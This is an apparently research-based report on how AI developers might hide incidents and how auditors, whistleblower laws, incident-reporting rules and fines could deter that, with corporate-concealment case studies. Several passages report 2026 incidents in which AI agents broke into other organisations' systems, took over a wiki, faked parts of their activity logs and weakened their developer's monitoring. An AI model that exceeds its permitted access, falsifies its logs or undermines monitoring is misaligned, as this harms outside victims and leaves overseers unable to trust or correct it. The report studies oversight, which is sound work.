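An evaluator in the first tier who found an undisclosed incident would need the company's permission to mention it, so this tier does little to deter concealment. The third tier is much better, but even METR can't see customer data, the design of the models or legally privileged information. METR could therefore miss an incident in a customer's account. Legal privilege could be a bigger gap, because companies often have lawyers direct inquiries into serious matters, which makes some of what the lawyers write and hear confidential. At OpenAI, the dispute about the German wiki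 was over whether legal advisers had resisted a wider search.

METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety") reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, wide access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation by the companies. The White House agreement on superintelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed in September, provides for independent reviews but doesn't set out how to conduct them. Until a law does, each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms.

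### Who pays auditors, and who picks them?

In Gujarat, auditors told the truth far more often once the plants no longer chose or paid them. AI developers choose their auditors, and some pay them too. Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. An auditor with such ties could lose more than one contract if it published something damaging.

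METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from developers and relying on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing any one developer's goodwill would not threaten its finances. But it accepts free use of developers' models and cannot work without their permission, so it may still be careful not to upset them. Wijk and colleagues' remarks about discouraging future invitations suggest that this concern influences even people who earn nothing from the developer.

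Alternatively, a public body could copy Gujarat's approach directly by assigning the auditors, checking their work and paying them from a fund that developers finance. But because so few qualified auditors are available, it might assign the same people the developers would have chosen.

Financial auditing has a weaker version of this arrangement. After Enron, US law made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a public company's auditor and created a board to inspect auditors, but the company still pays the auditor. An inspector of AI auditors could compare each auditor's report with the records that auditor saw, without replacing the whole audit market.

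Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a third approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would license private regulators, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. Competition might attract talent and money that a public agency couldn't. But developers could pick the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to measure regulators' results and withdraw licenses from those that performed badly. This raises the same problem as Bova's model of auditing, where careless auditors keep their payments if nobody learns what they missed.

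Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute don't depend on developers for their income, but they still need developers' permission unless the law gives them power to demand access. Compulsory access may well matter more than who pays the auditor, because a developer that has to accept audits can't punish an auditor by withholding the next one.

### What employees expose

Employees don't have to negotiate for access. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004, and identified who exposed each one. Detection depended on several groups. Employees exposed 17%, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%.

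Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Employees also had good reason to stay quiet. In 82% of the cases where the whistleblower's name was public, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing significant responsibilities.

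The figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed, so they don't measure how often employees knew about a fraud and said nothing. Researchers at AI developers may be more willing to speak up than employees of the companies in the study, because they can usually find other work and many joined out of concern about safety. But in the German wiki case, there was no defrauded government to pay a reward, and only a few people may know about any particular incident, which makes the source of a leak easier to guess.

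### Making informants harder to identify

If a regulator inspects a developer only after receiving a tip, the developer learns from the inspection that someone talked. If only three people knew about the incident, the developer has three suspects. Employees can foresee this and may never send a tip.

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel show that a regulator who responds too closely to reports makes intimidation easier, because the wrongdoer can infer from each intervention what the informant said. The regulator does better to sometimes act when reports are weak or when there are none, so that an intervention reveals less about what was reported. This protects informants even if they can't prove what they say.

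Say there is a 10% chance that an employee has sent a tip. If the regulator inspects only after tips, an inspection proves that there was one. Now suppose it inspects 60% of the time after a tip and 20% of the time without one. The chance that an inspection followed a tip is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

A manager who punished a suspected informant after every inspection would be acting without cause three times out of four. The second policy also reduces how much an employee's risk rises when they send a tip. If 60% of tips lead to an inspection under both policies, sending one raises the risk of an inspection, and so of retaliation, by 60 percentage points under the first policy but only 40 under the second, because an inspection might have happened anyway.

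Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest starting with the two inspection rates close enough together that people begin to report, then raising both in proportion. This strengthens enforcement without making an inspection reveal any more about who reported.

A related experiment suggests that the idea can work with real employees. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone. One version of the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had made one. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from a rate of 1.5% under ordinary questioning. People who report an unreported AI incident, like workers who report harassment by a supervisor, fear that somebody more powerful will find out, although the two complaints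 are very different.

Random inspections of AI developers' evaluation logs would catch some incidents by themselves and would also let inspectors follow up a tip without revealing that they had received one. However, inspectors would spend time at developers with nothing to hide. If they went straight to a log that only three people had seen, the developer could more easily guess who had tipped them off, so they would need to request many other logs too.

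### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

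The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that shares secrets with outside evaluators needs rules about who may send what, and an employee can break them with good intentions. But a company could also use broad confidentiality rules to get rid of staff who were too open with an auditor. The messages, together with whatever instructions the researchers had about dealing with METR, would settle the question, but neither is public.

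The dismissals could affect what other employees say, whichever account is correct. An engineer deciding whether to tell an evaluator about an unreported incident knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator, but not exactly what they did. The dismissals came in the same week that evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI over publication rights. Written rules on what staff may tell an auditor would help honest employees and make it easier to judge the company's explanation when it punishes someone.

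In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the non-disparagement terms and released most former employees from them. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also unlawfully discouraged staff from going to regulators.

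### What protection does the law give?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has given some AI employees whistleblower protection since January 2026. The EU AI Act extended the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to reports of AI Act violations from August 2026. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would create federal protection.

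| | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Violations of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and some security lapses |
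| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The company's reporting channel or public authorities; the public only under certain conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

California also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That standard would make a dismissal based on a vague charge of breaking confidentiality harder to defend in court.

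But the act covers few of the incidents that a developer could most easily conceal. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent takeover of a German wiki would probably not meet that test, so an employee who reported one would have to argue that the company's silence itself violated the act. California's older whistleblower law might help, because it protects any employee who tells the government or a manager about a suspected violation of the law, and entering someone's computer without permission can be a crime. Employees who report alarming but legal conduct get much less protection.

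In the EU, employees can go public and keep their protection if they have reported a violation to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public sooner if the danger is imminent or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation. The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. As in California, though, the protection generally covers only reports of breaches of the law.

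None of the three laws lists invited auditors among the people an employee can safely tell. A researcher who takes an undisclosed incident to METR may be doing what the company asked, but has no clear defense under these laws if the company later objects. The EU directive may offer a remedy, because it lets a company hire an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer gave its auditor that role, employees could report incidents to the auditor through the official channel.

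## What must developers report by law, and what has concealment cost those caught?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report a violation, so their value depends on what the law requires companies to report. In 2026, developers had to report little. California and the European Union had reporting laws in force for frontier developers, and New York's was due to start in January 2027, but it was doubtful whether any of them required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

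### The rules and their deadlines

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
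| EU AI Act, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities rule, adopted in 2023 | Material cybersecurity incidents at listed companies | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | No fixed amount |

SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

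- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

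Only the rule on deception can apply before any harm has occurred.

New York's criteria are otherwise the same, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, but New York's 72 hours can also begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. This difference could matter in a case like OpenAI's internal message board, which some staff had seen but whose meaning the company's leaders reportedly missed. A developer in New York would find it harder to argue that it had discovered nothing until an executive understood the evidence, though a court would still have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

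California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests. They will publish only anonymized totals, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Secrecy makes reporting less risky for developers, because they can tell the state without telling their customers. But it also prevents journalists and researchers from comparing what a developer told the state with what it told everyone else.

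The public can also file reports through California's new reporting channel (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), so the researchers who found the German wiki could have used it. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If they redact a document that the act requires them to publish, they must keep the full version for five years. The act doesn't require them to keep their agents' logs, which an investigator would need most.

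### Why California didn't require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

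Most of the definition didn't apply. The agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. They broke into another company's systems, but the rule on unauthorized access concerns the weights of a frontier model and also requires an injury.

It is less clear whether the rule on deception required a report. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. This happened during an evaluation designed to test hacking, so the exception for tests of deceptive behavior may not apply. Even if it doesn't, OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some researchers would say that it did, since hundreds of agents had joined an unauthorized attack. The act includes no measure for this, and in practice the developer makes the first judgment.

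California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If no developer has had an incident that meets the definition, there would be no reports whether or not developers were complying.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the breach its leaders have called for a stronger SB 53.

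### What OpenAI told the European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

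*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this arguably leaves out the Hugging Face breach. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the deadlines. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Signatories also agree to keep their incident records for at least five years. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the German wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into these categories.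 The agents flooded somebody's website, but it is disputed whether they breached its security.

Despite these doubts, OpenAI did tell the EU about the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic informed them of their incidents before the public knew. Even an unclear duty can therefore lead a developer to report, because staying silent might break the law. The timing may also have helped, since the Commission was about to gain the power to fine developers and Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

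OpenAI also filed a report about the wiki. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming this on September 7, but the spokesperson wouldn't say when the report arrived. If OpenAI filed before Reuters published its story on September 4, it had told a regulator about an incident it was keeping from the public; otherwise, the regulator may have learned about the incident from the news.

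The AI Office wasn't satisfied with what it had received about Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, although lawyers disputed whether the act applied. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents in the breach ran on an internal research model. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that a Commission official believed the act could apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission had not found a violation or imposed a fine.

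Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can send a developer a formal request for documents, with a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. California's emergency office can't send such requests under SB 53. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It sent its first requests on August 29. A fine for a misleading answer punishes concealment directly, and the AI Office doesn't first have to show that the incident was serious enough to report, though it does have to know what to ask about.

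### Near misses and internal incidents

In a brief published on September 18, GovAI criticized both California's and the EU's reporting systems. The Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold. The EU received a notice, but its rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons with one another. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents, and regulators to check that developers make the repairs they promise.

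Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. No US federal law clearly required it to disclose the incident sooner. The main federal hacking law doesn't help much either, because it applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization, and nobody at Google told the model to do that.

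Anthropic's experience suggests that a law could require developers to report near misses without overwhelming regulators, if it set a clear cutoff. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. That is about one in every 47,000 runs, and a regulator could handle that many reports, even from several developers. It could not handle a report every time an agent ignored an instruction. A reasonable cutoff would be entry into a system that belongs to somebody else, since that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk.

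The US securities rule requires listed companies to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents. It defines these incidents as unauthorized events on a company's own systems that endanger those systems or the information in them, so when one company's agents break into another's servers, the rule applies mainly to the victim. A listed developer whose agents had also taken over its own internal software, as OpenAI's did, might have to report that, but only if it decided the event was material. OpenAI wasn't listed at the time of the breach.

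Securities law penalizes the common practice of hiding an incident in a filing by describing it as something that might happen. In 2024 the information technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the Securities and Exchange Commission found that it had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already broken in. Many companies' warnings about AI are just as general, and they become misleading in the same way if the company knows that a material event they describe has already happened.

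### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the most developed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. The bill would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to a Commerce Department official within 72 hours. These incidents include loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt, so the requirement would probably cover an agent that breaks out of its sandbox.

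The table shows how each law would probably apply to some of the events of 2026. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Event | California and New York | European Union | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No report required, according to California officials | Disputed | Report probably required |
| Agents take over the German wiki | No report required | Unclear | Perhaps, if this counts as loss of control |
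| Agents weaken OpenAI's monitoring | Only if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not | Probably, if the agents used deception |
| Agents leave a sandbox but reach no outside system | Probably not | Probably not | Report probably required |

The bill would also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, and the very largest, probably about five companies, to undergo continuing assessment by a government-licensed verification organization. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the civil penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the law. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill as introduced gives the department no power to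 demand a developer's documents, so officials would depend on what the developer wrote in its report and what the auditors saw.

In exchange, states might lose some of their powers. The original text would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. This would probably bring more incidents to light overall, because the federal definition of an incident is wider than the state ones, but it would prevent states from later going further than Congress.

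On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full revised text had still not been released. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised the question of who would decide whether a state law was more protective. That could be hard to answer if, for example, a state had a longer reporting deadline but a wider definition of an incident.

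Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January expires and must be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both chambers in November and seem eager to investigate technology companies, but that the form of any AI legislation is still unclear.

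### Are the fines large enough?

In the earlier example, disclosure cost a developer $20 million. Concealment was the worse choice only if the chance of exposure exceeded D/(D + S), where D is the cost of disclosure and S is the extra penalty for concealment. Using each legal maximum as S shows how much the maximums differ. The EU figure assumes a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

| Law | Maximum S | Chance of exposure needed |
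|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 95% |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 87% |
| FRONTIER Act, 60 days late | $60 million | 25% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% |

California's fine alone hardly affects a developer's decision to disclose. A developer that expects to lose $20 million by disclosing would have to be almost certain of exposure before the fine changed its decision. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty works better because it grows the longer the developer stays silent. It also gives a developer that has already missed the deadline a reason to report sooner.

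These are maximums, and regulators rarely begin by imposing them. The real S also includes lost trust, lost permits and juries' anger, which have cost some companies far more than any fine for late reporting.

### Cruise and the pedestrian

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

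Cruise had video of all this. The next day it met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which says it saw only the footage up to the first stop. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the longer video on October 13, eleven days after the accident. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits because it considered the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

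A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. Cruise's representatives had tried to show regulators the dragging by playing the full video, but internet problems interrupted it and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. Cruise's written report to the US road safety regulator also left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed this false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

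Cruise had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to the road safety regulator and $112,500 to the California agency that licenses taxi services, bringing its total fines to about $2.1 million. The business losses were far larger. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion.

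A full account on October 3 would have hurt Cruise too. The DMV might have suspended the permits anyway, since a car that drags an injured person is unsafe even if its owner is candid. General Motors also cited competition and the cost of expanding when it gave up on robotaxis. But a company that reports a dangerous fault can repair it and ask for its permit back. Because Cruise had withheld the full account, it also had to persuade regulators to believe its next report.

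### Uber's payment to the hackers

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber they had stolen data on its users. They had taken records of about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers. Ten days earlier, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified about the company's data security to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating a previous breach.

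Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers who report flaws. It also had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. This was clearly concealment, because Uber created a false record and hid the breach from an agency that was asking about the same subject.

Uber concealed the breach for a year. It got a new chief executive in 2017, and an outside law firm that its board had hired to investigate the security team discovered the breach. Uber announced it that November, before any journalist, regulator or customer had found it. While the breach was still secret, the same hackers tried to extort the training site Lynda.com.

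In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia over its concealment of a 2016 data breach. A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and hiding a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years of probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

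Target's 2013 data breach gives a rough idea of what Uber might have paid if it had disclosed its own breach promptly. Hackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the retailer, which announced the theft within days of confirming it, although a journalist had published the story a day earlier. Target later paid 47 states and the District of Columbia $18.5 million. If Uber could have settled for a similar sum, hiding its breach made its $148 million settlement with the states eight times as large. At those amounts, concealment costs less on average only if the chance of exposure is below 12.5% (18.5/148). This comparison covers only the state settlements. Target's total costs were much higher, because banks had to replace the stolen cards.

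Sullivan's conviction may deter concealment where Uber's settlement doesn't, because a criminal record stays with the employee who decides to hide an incident. A company's shareholders pay its fines, and the employee may have left by the time anyone finds out.

### Tesla's missing crash data

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

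Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers it couldn't find this file. About five years after the crash, a hacker working for the lawyers recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. It has called its handling of the data clumsy but denied hiding anything on purpose.

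In August 2025, a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash. It held Tesla liable for about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the amount could still change.

Before the trial, Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded. But the verdict was about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers. The jurors heard about the missing data, which may have made them angrier, but nobody can say how much of the $200 million was due to it. If Tesla had handed over the file in 2019, the victims would have had strong evidence sooner, and Tesla might have settled then for less.

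This case is the closest of the four to a dispute over an AI agent's logs, because the important record went automatically to the developer and the outside copy disappeared. The victims' lawyers could recover that copy because they had the chip it was stored on, and a deleted file's contents often stay on a chip until something overwrites them. The owner of a website that agents have entered has none of the developer's hardware to examine.

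### Volkswagen's software

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by testing three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had paid for the tests, hoping to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another up to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. The researchers published the results in May 2014.

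Even then, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for an update that didn't solve the problem. Regulators repeated the tests and threatened not to approve the company's next models. In September 2015, 16 months after the publication and about seven years after the first sales, Volkswagen admitted what the software did. Employees had also destroyed documents, and the company later pleaded guilty to fraud and obstruction of justice.

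The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion worldwide. In the United States, its criminal and civil penalties came to $4.3 billion, or about $7,300 for each of the 590,000 cars involved. Volkswagen had expected far less, and in defending itself against investors' lawsuits it cited a 2014 case in which Hyundai and Kia had paid $100 million, or $91 per car, for overstating the fuel economy of about 1.1 million cars. At that rate, Volkswagen would have paid about $54 million. The actual U.S. penalties were about 80 times larger, but they couldn't deter the company because it hadn't expected them.

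Most of that money was punishment for the fraud itself, and Volkswagen would have owed much of it even if it had confessed in May 2014. But over the next 16 months, it sold more of the cars and lied to regulators who were by then asking the right questions.

### The cases nobody knows about

In three of these cases, evidence survived outside the company's control. Another agency knew about Cruise's accident, the victims' lawyers had the Tesla's computer, and anyone could buy a Volkswagen and drive it. Outsiders recognized no such evidence of Uber's breach, which stayed hidden until new managers took over. An incident inside a developer's sandbox is most like Uber's breach.

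The four companies' losses also don't show how often concealment fails, because all four were caught. If ten companies had hidden a breach like Uber's and only one had been exposed, at a cost of $148 million, the average cost of hiding would have been $14.8 million, less than the $18.5 million Target paid the states. Concealment would have saved the other nine money, and nobody would have heard of them. The estimate based on Arthur Andersen's clients, that about two frauds stayed hidden for each one that came to light, suggests that such companies exist, but it doesn't cover AI.

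The record of AI incidents has the same problem. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 incidents from 2026 and warns that its sample can't show how often agents misbehave, because it includes only incidents that were disclosed.

Famous cases may also affect outsiders and insiders differently. Someone who has only read about Uber and Volkswagen will probably overestimate the risk of hiding an incident. An executive whose company has kept three incidents quiet without consequences knows more about that risk and has less reason to fear it.

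## Do auditors, regulators and advocacy groups deter more together than alone?

An executive who has hidden several incidents without consequences may have been lucky that nobody found them, that somebody who found one couldn't prove it, or that nobody acted when the proof came out. Different outsiders are good at finding, confirming and penalizing incidents, so how much they deter together depends on how well each one's work supports the others'.

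### Finding, confirming and penalizing

In the earlier example, three independent watchers had a 27% chance between them of finding an incident. Suppose that somebody can confirm 60% of what they find, and that half of the confirmed cases lead to a penalty. The chance that the developer pays for its silence is then

0.27 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 8.1%

If disclosing an incident costs a developer $20 million, and concealing it carries a 27% chance of having to pay that cost plus a penalty, concealment becomes the worse choice once the penalty exceeds about $54 million. If the chance is 8.1%, the penalty has to exceed about $227 million.

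Adding more independent watchers has a limited effect. Three more would raise the chance of finding the incident to 47%, but the chance of a penalty to only 14%. Even if outsiders found every incident, the chance of a penalty would be only 30%.

Improving the other two steps together helps more than the sum of improving each alone. The overall chance of a penalty would rise from 8% to 12% if outsiders confirmed 90% of findings instead of 60%, or if 75% of confirmed cases led to a penalty instead of 50%. Both changes together would raise it to 18%, a gain of 10 percentage points, which is more than the 8 points from adding the two separate gains. Groups that do different jobs therefore make each other more effective, while each extra group doing the same job adds less than the one before.

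Publicity can impose a cost without a regulator. Suppose that a $60 million penalty is half fine and half lost trust, and that the developer loses the trust as soon as somebody confirms the incident. The developer also bears the $20 million cost of disclosure at that point. Silence then costs the developer about $10.5 million on average, compared with $6.5 million if it bore no costs until a regulator acted. Silence is still cheaper than disclosure, and the $10.5 million figure depends on customers caring about what the developer did to somebody else.

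### The weakest step for AI

Which step is weakest depends on where the incident happened. If it stayed inside a sandbox, the hardest step is finding it, which has to happen before anyone can confirm or penalize it.

Penalties have been the weakest step for the 2026 incidents that left traces on other people's systems. Volunteers found many of these incidents and OpenAI confirmed several, but no regulator is known to have fined the company for any of them.

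Confirmation usually came from OpenAI itself, which makes it weaker evidence than it appears. Outsiders could not check Asymmetric Security's claim about 55 organizations' websites against OpenAI's logs. An invited auditor might have been able to, but auditors had no standing right to investigate such claims.

### Grading developers on incident reporting

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to affect developers' reputations directly. The July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with grades from seven outside reviewers. No company scored above a C+. The index uses evidence collected up to June 3, before the Hugging Face breach.

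One of the indicators is about reporting serious incidents and notifying governments, but it has no grade of its own. Reviewers see the facts FLI has collected and give a single grade for information sharing, which covers ten indicators.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Information sharing | What FLI found on notifying governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | Written procedures for reports under California and EU law |
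| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | An aim to share information if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Nothing |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | Nothing |

The other three companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, are Chinese. China requires them to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, which is a different kind of incident.

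OpenAI's entry comes from its own answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI had found no public information on the subject for the previous edition, so OpenAI's admission came to light only through the survey. The answer is odd because OpenAI had signed the EU code of practice, which commits it to reporting serious incidents. OpenAI may have thought the question was about its own policies.

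The admission doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much, since it received the same grade for information sharing as Google DeepMind. Reviewers also decide for themselves how to weigh the indicators, so a company can't tell how much a better reporting policy would improve its grade.

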